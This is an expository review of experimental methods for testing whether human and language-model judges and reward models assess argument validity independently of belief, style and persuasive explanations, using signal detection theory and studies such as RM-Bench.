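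The eight forms come from four basic ones, each with a positive and a negative version of the rule. The positive versions look like this:

| Form | Rule | Second premise | Conclusion | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A, then B | A | B | Valid |
| Denying the antecedent | If A, then B | Not A | Not B | Invalid |
| Affirming the consequent | If A, then B | B | A | Invalid |
| Modus tollens | If A, then B | Not B | Not A | Valid |

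Using all four forms rules out several shortcuts. With only the first and third, a judge could succeed by checking whether the second premise repeats the "if" part of the rule. That strategy fails when the other two are added, because an argument that denies the "if" part is invalid. Rejecting every argument that contains "not" also fails, since one of the two forms that contain it is valid. The negative rules ("If A, then not B") keep this balance, and half of all the arguments are valid.

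Kean and Boix-Adsera used the set to look for the part of a model's internal activity that supports logical inference. They found a two-dimensional subspace in Qwen3-8B and a one-dimensional one in Gemma-4-12B. When they kept only this subspace, the models still judged the arguments well. When they removed it, accuracy fell to about chance, while performance on most other tasks barely dropped. They had located the subspace using English arguments, but the results also held for the nonwords. That suggests these models track something about an argument's form that doesn't depend on its vocabulary. It doesn't show that the models can set aside prior beliefs, because many of the English items don't conflict with any. In one, the premises are that a desk is pink if it is cool and that it is pink, and the model must judge whether it follows that the desk is cool.

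For the second, simpler set, Chan and colleagues wrote 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," using 20 pairs of names and 380 pairs of activities. Each prompt has an invalid version in which the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead. They gave both versions to 13 base models, language models trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

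Most of the models completed nearly all the prompts by picking the name that had appeared only once and repeating what the first sentence said about that person. For the valid prompt this gives "Sam made dinner", which follows, and for the invalid one it gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't. A test with valid prompts alone would have made these models appear to reason well. The exceptions were mostly garbled versions of the expected sentence, for instance with the two meals mixed up, and not cases of avoiding the fallacy.

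Chan and colleagues conclude that a base model isn't trying to reason correctly, so its output is neither good logic nor a genuine fallacy. The task also contributes to the result, because a writer has to conclude something after "Therefore," and the invalid premises support nothing interesting. An experiment on judges should let them reject the argument, as Kean and Boix-Adsera do by asking whether the conclusion necessarily follows.

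### How much belief distorts judgments of validity

Evans and colleagues showed that people are more likely to miss a flaw in an argument when they find its conclusion believable. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with two arguments of the same invalid form. In the first, the premises are that all students read and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The second replaces essay writers with professors, so the conclusion is that some students are professors. People spot the mistake more easily in the second.

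Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the same tendency in ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy, which are how much better a model does on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible and how much better it does on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, recognized 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones, a difference of 39.1 points. The difference for invalid arguments was 30.5 points, so the average was 34.8.

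| Model | Content effect, immediate answer (points) | After step-by-step reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 21.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 12.9 | −0.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 18.2 | 2.1 |

Reasoning step by step removed most of the effect in every model but one, so experimenters comparing judges should give them all the same opportunity to reason.

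The study also measured the models' internal activity, which shifts in one direction when a model classifies an argument as valid and in another when it classifies a statement as true. In the two models that the paper examines most closely, these directions had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This overlap affects the models' judgments, since shifting a model's activity in the "true" direction could make it classify an invalid argument as valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training texts, where valid arguments usually have true premises too. If so, the models have learned the same confounding that matched pairs are meant to remove.

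Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, including some much stronger ones, on 160 syllogisms. They labeled each syllogism as valid or invalid and, separately, its conclusion as believable or unbelievable. They measured belief bias as accuracy where logic and belief agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) minus accuracy where the two conflict. The average bias was 10.8 points.

This figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted all nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. The paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A judge that rejected every syllogism without reading it would score 78% in the first group and 26% in the second, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points.

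The paper also reports how many valid arguments each model accepted and how many of its acceptances were correct. From these figures, we can calculate the bias each model would have shown if it had ignored believability and accepted valid and invalid arguments at its usual rates. The last column of the table gives the results.

| Model | Reported belief bias (points) | Expected with no influence of belief (points) |
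|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +20.8 | +9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.9 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | −7.9 | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 |

The largest reported bias, for Llama 3.2 3B, comes almost entirely from how often the model rejected arguments, since it accepted only 16% of the valid ones. Gemma 3 27B appears to have the opposite of a belief bias, but it accepted about half of the invalid arguments, which alone would have produced an even lower figure, so belief still shifted its judgments in the usual direction. Across all 14 models, the unbalanced groups account for roughly 7 of the 10.8 points. Leaving out the nonsense items would have solved the problem, because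 the four combinations of validity and believability would then have contained 18, 20, 20 and 22 syllogisms.

The four best models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) were at least 99% accurate and had a reported bias of less than 2 points. These models date from 2025, and judges have improved since. Plain syllogisms are probably too easy to show whether style or belief interferes with a strong current judge's logic, so experimenters need longer or less formal arguments.

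### Personal attacks and other everyday arguments

An everyday argument can still be good after an edit makes it formally invalid. For example, "If a bridge is safe, it passes the load test; this bridge passed; so it is safe" is invalid, but passing is good evidence of safety if safe bridges pass and unsafe ones seldom do. Changing "all" to "most" can also make an argument invalid without making it bad. To make an everyday argument bad, an edit has to make the premises irrelevant or insufficient, and whether it does can depend on the surrounding conversation.

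Personal attacks are a good example. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, separates attacks meant to silence an opponent from critical questions about an opponent's authority. The reply "But you have never inspected a bridge in your life" is a fallacy if it answers the results of a load test, because the results don't depend on who reads them out. It is a fair challenge if it answers "Trust me, I'm an expert on bridges." This pair is unusually clean because the reply that the judge rates stays the same word for word, and only the remark before it changes.

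The largest body of experiments on such replies comes from Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels at the University of Amsterdam. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats a fallacy as a move that breaks a rule of reasonable discussion, such as the rule that nobody may prevent others from stating or questioning a view. Their 2011 paper, *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*, summarizes about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy. Participants read short dialogues between two people and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

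| Reply | Fallacious version | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Argument from ignorance (true because nobody has disproved it) | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Accusation of self-interest | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| "You do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

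Participants rated the sound replies higher in nearly every comparison. The clearest exception was one form of the appeal to consequences, with ratings of 3.92 and 4.39. The three kinds of personal attack kept the same order in eight repetitions of the experiment, including ones in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia.

Fallacies like these are often rude, so participants might have been rating politeness rather than reasoning. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), an earlier paper from the same project, describes how the researchers tried to prevent this. In each of six studies, Dutch secondary school pupils rated 48 dialogues, 36 with a fallacy and 12 without. All the dialogues followed a fixed pattern, and sound replies could also begin rudely, with openers such as "Are you out of your mind?" In one sound example, a scientist claims to have impeccable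 integrity, and the other speaker answers that the scientist has twice been caught tampering with results. The reply is harsh but relevant to the claim.

The researchers tested the politeness explanation in two further ways. First, they set the dialogues in domestic, political and scientific discussions. Pupils judged fallacies more severely in scientific discussions, where argument matters most, than in political ones. Both settings are formal, so a concern for manners should have produced similar ratings. Second, the researchers asked 24 pupils for a total of 288 explanations of some of their ratings. Of the 170 explanations they could interpret, 86% concerned the quality of the argument and 11% concerned politeness. The other 118 were missing or impossible to classify, so the true share for politeness is uncertain. In a Spanish version of the study, politeness accounted for 33% of the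 interpretable explanations.

These checks are fairly convincing for personal attacks but much less so for threats. A rude opener can be added to any reply, but the rudeness of "I'll smash you in the mouth" is part of its content, so no sound reply can match it. The sound and fallacious dialogues also follow the same pattern but involve different topics and accusations, so any difference in ratings has to be judged from the average over many dialogues rather than from a single pair.

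### Strong and weak fallacies

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford object to treating the traditional fallacies as simply bad arguments. On their Bayesian view, an argument is strong to the extent that its premises should change a person's degree of belief in the conclusion, and arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength. For example, the argument from ignorance "Nobody has found a crack in this bridge, so there isn't one" is weak if nobody has looked, but strong if three teams have searched with ultrasound.

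The same analysis applies to the invalid bridge argument. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a conclusion after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose that half of the old bridges in a county are safe, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and that every safe bridge passes the load test. If one in ten unsafe bridges also passes, a pass is ten times more likely for a safe bridge, and the odds of safety rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If nine in ten unsafe bridges pass, the probability rises only to 53%. The argument "Safe bridges pass, this bridge passed, so it is safe" is invalid in both cases, but the pass is good evidence of safety in the first case and nearly worthless in the second.

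A binary valid/invalid label is correct when the judge is asked whether the conclusion must be true, but it causes problems when the judge is asked whether the argument is good or convincing. In the second case, a judge that accepts the invalid argument at 91% has made no obvious mistake, but its answer is still scored as wrong. The size of the validity effect also becomes hard to interpret, because it depends on how much strength the edits removed. Two researchers could test the same judge with different fallacies and reach different conclusions about its logic.

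For everyday arguments, recording how strong each version is, for instance by having people rate it in plain wording, is therefore better. The experimenter can also state the relevant numbers in the argument and edit those. Changing "one in ten unsafe bridges also passes" to "nine in ten unsafe bridges also pass" turns a strong argument into a weak one with almost no change in wording, and the experimenter can calculate the difference in strength exactly.

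The Bayesian view fits some fallacies better than others. A threat of violence provides no evidence for a conclusion, not even weak evidence, and its fault is that it stops the discussion. The ratings that van Eemeren and colleagues collected range from 1.86 for direct threats to 4.45 for "you do it too". We would expect such variation if people were sensitive to argument strength, but they may just consider some breaches of the rules worse than others. The researchers deliberately chose clear-cut examples of each fallacy, so we can infer little from their averages about how people would rate a strong argument from ignorance.

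### An instruction that spoils the pair

Swapping two phrases in a syllogism doesn't require a rewriting model, but altering longer texts often does, and the result then depends heavily on the instruction. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, which introduced the CALM collection of tests for model judges, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. They told a model to keep an answer's conclusion and style but to make its reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible".

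These instructions conflict because making reasoning convoluted changes its style as well as its logic. Applied to the bridge argument, they might produce "Bridges being what they are, and tests being passed by some of them, whose safety is in a sense the passing, this one, having passed, is safe." A judge may reject this because it doesn't follow or because it is unreadable, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone. The reversed conditional also contains an error, but it reads as smoothly as the original.

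The scoring adds to the problem because Ye and colleagues count a judge as robust if it prefers the same answer before and after the edit. For a validity edit, keeping the same preference is correct only if the edited answer was already the worse of the two. Even then, a judge that chooses answers for their clear prose would score just as well.

A safer instruction names the one step to break and tells the model to leave the rest alone. For the bridge argument, it could say: "Reverse the first sentence, so that safety guarantees passing. Leave the other sentences unchanged. Do not add hesitations, comments or signs that anything is wrong." For a longer text, the experimenter can choose the sentence the inference depends on and have the model rewrite only that sentence, at about the same length and in the same tone. The model then has little opportunity to weaken the rest of the argument.

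## Crossing style with validity and measuring each effect

Crossing style rewrites with validity edits, as in the four versions of the bridge argument, also shows whether changing the style affects how well the judge can follow the logic.

### The arithmetic of four versions

Suppose a judge reads many arguments in all four versions and accepts these shares of them. The figures are invented.

| | Valid | Invalid | Difference (points) |
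|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| **Ornate** | 91% | 48% | 43 |
| **Difference (points)** | 11 | 18 | |

The validity effect is the average of the last column, (50 + 43)/2 = 46.5 points, and the style effect is the average of the bottom row, (11 + 18)/2 = 14.5 points. The interaction is the change in the validity effect from plain to ornate style, 43 − 50 = −7 points.

This judge mostly follows the logic, but ornate wording also helps an argument, especially an invalid one. The figures don't support the obvious interpretation of the −7, that ornate wording clouds the judge's reasoning.

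The interaction is also harder to measure than the other two effects because it is a difference between differences. If each percentage came from 100 separate arguments, the standard error would be about 4 points for the style effect and 8 points for the interaction, so an interaction of −7 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same arguments in all four versions usually reduces the error, since an argument that is easy to accept in one version tends to be easy to accept in the others.

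### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Acceptance rates can't exceed 100%, so the judge's 80% rate for plain valid arguments can rise by at most 20 points, while its 30% rate for plain invalid arguments can rise by up to 70. Anything that makes the judge more willing to accept all arguments will therefore tend to raise the lower rate more, shrinking the gap between valid and invalid even if the judge tells them apart as well as before.

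Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, deals with this by converting each percentage to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 98% has a z of about 2. Near the ceiling, a few percentage points therefore count for a lot. If H is the acceptance rate for valid arguments and F the rate for invalid ones, then

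d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Discriminability, d', is 0 for a judge that accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, is 0 when the judge wrongly rejects valid arguments as often as it wrongly accepts invalid ones. A negative c means the judge leans towards acceptance.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
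| **Plain** | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.52 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| **Ornate** | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.34 | −0.05 | 1.39 | −0.65 |

Discriminability barely changes, while the criterion falls by about half a unit. The ornate wording made the judge more willing to accept any argument, valid or invalid, but had little effect on its ability to tell them apart. If the judge had accepted 60% of the ornate invalid arguments instead of 48%, d' would have dropped to 1.09, a real loss of discrimination.

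#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of its strength, and that the judge accepts the argument if that impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. d' is the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centers. If the curves have different widths, d' changes when the threshold moves, so a shift in the judge's readiness to accept arguments can again look like a change in discrimination.

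The model describes a single judge, so pooling data from different judges can give a misleading d'. For example, suppose two judges each have a d' of 2, but one is lenient (c = −1) and the other is strict (c = 1). The lenient judge accepts 98% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments, and the strict judge accepts 50% and 2%. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.28. Researchers should therefore calculate d' for each judge separately, or fit a statistical model that lets judges differ.

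A judge that accepts every valid argument also has no finite d', because the z-score of 100% is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts for both valid and invalid arguments. But when a strong judge makes almost no mistakes, its d' depends heavily on that correction, so it is better to use harder arguments.

With many arguments, it is convenient to estimate everything at once by probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

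z(probability of acceptance) = b₀ + b₁V + b₂S + b₃VS

Here V is ½ for valid and −½ for invalid arguments, and S is ½ for ornate and −½ for plain ones. The coefficient b₁ is the average d'. From plain to ornate, d' changes by b₃ and c changes by −b₂. In the invented example, b₁ is 1.38, b₂ is 0.49 and b₃ is 0.02. The same regression can include terms for individual judges and arguments.

### The dispute over believable conclusions

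Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the results of crossed experiments reflect worse reasoning or a greater tendency to accept arguments. Their experiments varied how believable the conclusion was instead of the style, but the analysis is the same.

The best-known design comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. One of their valid arguments is roughly that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things aren't cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the argument invalid but leaves the conclusion unchanged. Swapping them throughout keeps the argument valid but gives it the hard-to-believe conclusion that some cigarettes aren't addictive. The four versions are therefore closely matched, although each participant saw each type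 of problem on a different topic, such as police dogs or millionaires. In most conditions, the premises were embedded in short passages written like news articles.

The table shows how often people accepted the conclusions in the three 1983 experiments (with 24, 64 and 32 participants) and in a 2010 experiment. The d' values are calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable | Interaction (points) | d', believable | d', unbelievable |
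|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, first | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% | −38 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| 1983, second | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% | −29 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| 1983, third | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% | −23 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 2010 | 86% | 61% | 68% | 32% | −11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of believable conclusions, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. When conclusions were unbelievable, people accepted valid ones 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones. One explanation Evans and colleagues offered was that people check the logic only when they disagree with a conclusion, and otherwise accept it. In most later theories, too, people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

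Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged this view in 2010. They asked people how confident they were in each verdict, which shows how H and F would change if the same person were stricter or more lenient. H plotted against F formed a curve, as signal detection theory predicts, and the believable and unbelievable arguments lay on the same curve. Belief had apparently changed how readily people accepted a conclusion, but not how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that the plot is a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. Dube, Rotello and Heit defended their analysis the same year.

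In a much larger later study, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed 22 data sets from 993 people with a model that allowed for differences between people, syllogisms and studies. Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The results were also consistent with the equal-width assumption. When the researchers deliberately ignored differences between people, the curves for unbelievable arguments appeared to have unequal widths, so some earlier evidence against the simple model may have come from pooling data across people.

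This is strong evidence that belief has no general effect on discriminability. However, d' is clearly lower for believable conclusions in the 1983 data, so a shift in criterion can't fully account for those percentages. The lower d' may be due to the small samples and to pooling different people in the calculation. Trippas and colleagues also report signs that belief affects discrimination differently depending on people's reasoning ability, which an average can hide.

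#### Measures that mistake one for the other

Many studies, like that of Poddar and colleagues, measure belief bias by comparing accuracy when belief and logic agree with accuracy when they conflict. In *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Rotello and Heit (2014) show algebraically that this difference depends only on how much more often people accept believable conclusions than unbelievable ones.

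In the invented example, the judge accepts 91% of ornate valid arguments and rejects 70% of plain invalid ones, so its accuracy averages 80.5% when style and logic agree. When they conflict, its accuracy averages 66%, with 80% correct on plain valid arguments and 52% on ornate invalid ones. The 14.5-point difference equals the style effect.

Rotello and Heit illustrate the danger with an experiment that used only abstract syllogisms, whose content was neither believable nor unbelievable. Two groups judged the same syllogisms, half of them valid, but the researchers had told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. If we treat the first group's judgments as if they concerned believable arguments and the second group's as if they concerned unbelievable ones, accuracy is 74% where "belief" and logic agree and 44% where they conflict, a 30-point difference due entirely to what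 people expected.

Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a content effect of the same form for language models, and Lampinen and colleagues also measure content effects as an advantage when belief supports the logic. These scores show that belief influences a judge's verdicts, but d' is needed to show whether belief makes the judge worse at telling valid from invalid arguments.

#### Two ways to accept more

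If a judge accepts ornate arguments more often, even d' and c cannot show whether it applies a lower threshold to them or finds them stronger and applies the same threshold. This is because lowering the threshold by half a unit and raising both bell curves by half a unit produce identical acceptance rates.

*A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* sets out these rival explanations for believable conclusions, and Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, favor the lower threshold. Whether the same holds for style is unknown. Relaxing the standard for a conclusion one already believes would make sense, but the reason to relax it for a well-written sentence is less obvious, so style seems at least as likely to make the argument seem stronger as to lower the threshold.

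### Expressive lectures

The "Dr. Fox" studies of the 1970s crossed substance with something much closer to style. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly first had an actor, introduced as Dr. Myron L. Fox, give a charming but nearly empty talk to professionals in education and mental health. The audience rated it favorably, but this was weak evidence about delivery because nobody heard a dull version or a version with more content.

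Ware and Reed Williams made the comparison in 1975. Their actor recorded six lectures that combined expressive or flat delivery with a large, medium or small amount of content, and students rated a lecture and took a test on the material. The expressive lectures got better ratings, which hardly depended on how much content they had. But students who watched an expressive lecture also did better on the test.

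The test makes this experiment useful, because the ratings alone would suggest that delivery merely fools people. If expressive delivery helps students learn, some of the extra credit is deserved. In a 1982 review of the follow-up experiments, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry found that delivery affected ratings much more than test scores, while content affected test scores more than ratings, so most of the extra credit was probably undeserved. An ornate argument could likewise be easier to follow than a plain one, and asking judges to restate the argument would show whether it is.

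However, the amount of content in a lecture does not determine its validity, since a lecture with few facts can still contain valid reasoning. Written arguments also have no equivalent of an actor's voice and gestures.

### One argument at a time, or two

So far the judge has seen one argument at a time and accepted or rejected it. In a forced-choice design, the judge instead sees two versions and must pick the better one, so it doesn't need a threshold for accepting an argument.

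Signal detection theory connects the two methods. If a judge has a discriminability of d' for single arguments, it should pick the valid version from a pair in the same style with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ converts a z-score to a probability. The √2 appears because the judge's impressions of both versions vary. For pairs that differ in style, the prediction depends on why the judge accepts ornate arguments more often. The table uses the invented example, with d' rounded to 1.38 in both styles and a shift of 0.49 towards acceptance.

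| Pair | Choice | If only the threshold moves | If ornate arguments seem stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and invalid, same style | Valid | 84% | 84% |
| Ornate valid, plain invalid | Valid | 84% | 91% |
| Plain valid, ornate invalid | Valid | 84% | 74% |
| Ornate valid, plain valid | Ornate | 50% | 64% |

Forced choice can help separate explanations that acceptance rates can't. If a judge chooses the ornate and plain versions of an argument about equally often, yet accepts the ornate one more often when it appears alone, it has probably lowered its threshold for accepting ornate arguments. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the judge could also apply a lower standard to the ornate version when comparing the two.

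Trippas and colleagues used forced choice to check their model without relying on confidence ratings. They showed people two, three or four abstract syllogisms at once. In some trials people had to find the only valid syllogism, and in others the only invalid one.

| Syllogisms shown | Found the valid one | Found the invalid one | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 43% | 33% |
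| 4 | 38% | 34% | 25% |

If the widths are equal, people should do equally well at the two tasks, and the differences in success were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with two syllogisms gives no information about the widths, because both tasks then involve one valid and one invalid syllogism. People did not do much better than guessing.

Single verdicts show whether a judge would accept an argument on its own. This matters when the judge approves applications, checks reports or decides whether to trust an answer. Forced choice shows which of two versions the judge prefers, which matters when the judge ranks candidates or when developers train a model on its preferences. The results can differ because a judge may nearly always prefer the valid version to the invalid one and still accept both when it sees them separately.

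Forced choice is more sensitive to small differences, but a judge that sees two nearly identical arguments side by side may notice the changed sentence and work out what the experiment is about. The order of the two versions can also sway the choice. Numerical ratings avoid both problems if the judge sees the versions separately. However, a scale from 1 to 7 has a ceiling, just as percentages do, so an interaction in average ratings can mislead in the same way.

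### Right and wrong answers in three styles

The most widely used crossed design for model judges applies forced choice to reward models. These models score answers, and developers use the scores to train other models to produce high-scoring answers. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

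The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o put factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled several solutions from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect. The safety pairs contrast a refusal with a helpful reply. GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question.

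| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A pair is "easy" if the right answer has the richer style and "hard" if the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignores style should do equally well on both. One leading model of 2024 scored 46.6% on the hard pairs, worse than guessing. The benchmark compares the two answers' scores without using a threshold, so a gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs means that style affects the scores themselves.

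Researchers still use the design. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on ordinary preference data, then retrained it after reweighting the examples to try to make it rely less on style.

| Pairs | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed (66.9% before and 66.4% after), so the total alone would not have shown the improvement. Most of the 14-point fall on easy pairs is the loss of an advantage that the model had gained from style. By the forced-choice formula, reweighting reduced the effect of being right from about 0.68 to 0.56 standard deviations, and the effect of having the richer style from about 0.95 to 0.33. These figures are rough because they combine different subjects and steps of style, but they suggest that the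 model lost two thirds of its style preference and a little of its ability to recognize right answers. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, which makes a large improvement on RM-Bench less surprising. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

RM-Bench's pairs are less closely matched than its layout suggests. The concise versions of the right chat answers average 40 tokens (word fragments) and the detailed ones 351, so the shortening must remove information as well as words. A reward model that scores the longer text higher may be rewarding the extra information. Two separately sampled solutions to a mathematics problem can also differ by far more than one faulty step. The normal pairs hold the style category constant, but surface features may still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one within a category.

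### Explanations for answers about images

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies signal detection to current model judges and compares plain with persuasive wording. In its test, JUPE, a judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The text accompanying the answer varies while the answer stays the same.

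The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models, with 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, along with explanations of 80 to 100 words. Plain explanations justify the answer in ordinary language, while others present the step-by-step reasoning the model produced with the answer. For the persuasive explanations, the model rewrote that reasoning using 41 techniques, including flattery, threats, expert endorsement and storytelling, and was told to preserve the evidence.

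Two controls test whether any text would have the same effect. The vacuous explanation sounds scholarly but contains no information about the question, with phrases such as "key visual elements" and "a coherent interpretation emerges". The mismatched explanation is the reasoning for a different question from the same field.

The fourteen judges came from five model families. Eight have downloadable weights and six are proprietary. The table gives their average acceptance rates and the changes in c and d' relative to answers without an explanation.

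| Text with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous explanation | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched explanation | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

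Any explanation that supported the answer made the judges more likely to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Even among incorrect answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36–39% were accepted after a supporting explanation appeared, compared with 10% for the vacuous text. Total accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which concealed a rise of more than 12 points in accepted errors.

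The vacuous text made the judges slightly stricter, so length and a learned tone aren't enough to make judges accept an answer. The mismatched text made them reject more than half of the correct answers. They were evidently judging the explanation too, although they were asked only about the answer.

#### Where style comes in

The shift of about −0.4 is mostly an effect of content, because it comes from comparing an answer that has a supporting reason with one that has none. The comparison closest to a style rewrite is between the step-by-step reasoning and its persuasive versions, where the criterion moved slightly towards rejection, from −0.45 to −0.39. Plain and persuasive explanations had the same effect.

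Cai and colleagues also had three language models rate how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with how many incorrect answers the judges stopped rejecting. In the version whose writer could see the image, threats, the highest-rated technique, reduced rejections by 15.2 points, and packing the text with information, the lowest-rated, reduced them by 14.4.

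Rhetoric may still sway these judges. The rhetoric tested was mild, with no technique averaging above 2.97 on the five-point scale. One persuasive text about a chart, for example, adds little more than an appeal to a "straightforward standard everyone would agree on". The techniques also had similar effects, between 9.1 and 15.2 points, and the judges disagreed about which worked best, so there was little consistent variation for any rating to predict.

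Plain explanations produced no clear change in discriminability, but the data don't rule out a substantial one. The 95% interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The average acceptance rates without explanations imply a d' of only about 0.5, so the interval includes both a loss of a third and a gain of a half.

Judges differed widely around these averages. After reading an explanation, the eight open models' rejection rate for incorrect answers fell by about 20 points, and the rate for four of the proprietary models fell by 4 to 13 points. The content of the explanations hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Its d' rose by 0.50 after plain explanations, but it also rose by 0.29 after the vacuous text, so the content of the explanations can't be the whole reason.

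The questions were difficult for the judges, who answered only 52% of them correctly on their own. A second set of 70 easy questions, each with a deliberately wrong answer, shows that difficulty isn't the only cause. The judges answered 93% of these correctly without help, but with persuasive explanations they rejected 77% of the wrong answers, down from 84%. This set had no plain explanations, so it can't show whether the persuasive wording contributed to the drop.

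#### From images to arguments

An explanation of a wrong answer usually contains a false description of the image, such as that one line on a chart ends below another when it ends above. The reasoning that follows may be correct. Because the fault is a false premise, JUPE tests something closer to soundness than to validity. To find the fault, a judge has to compare the text with the image. A judge that may be misreading the image has some reason to trust a clear description.

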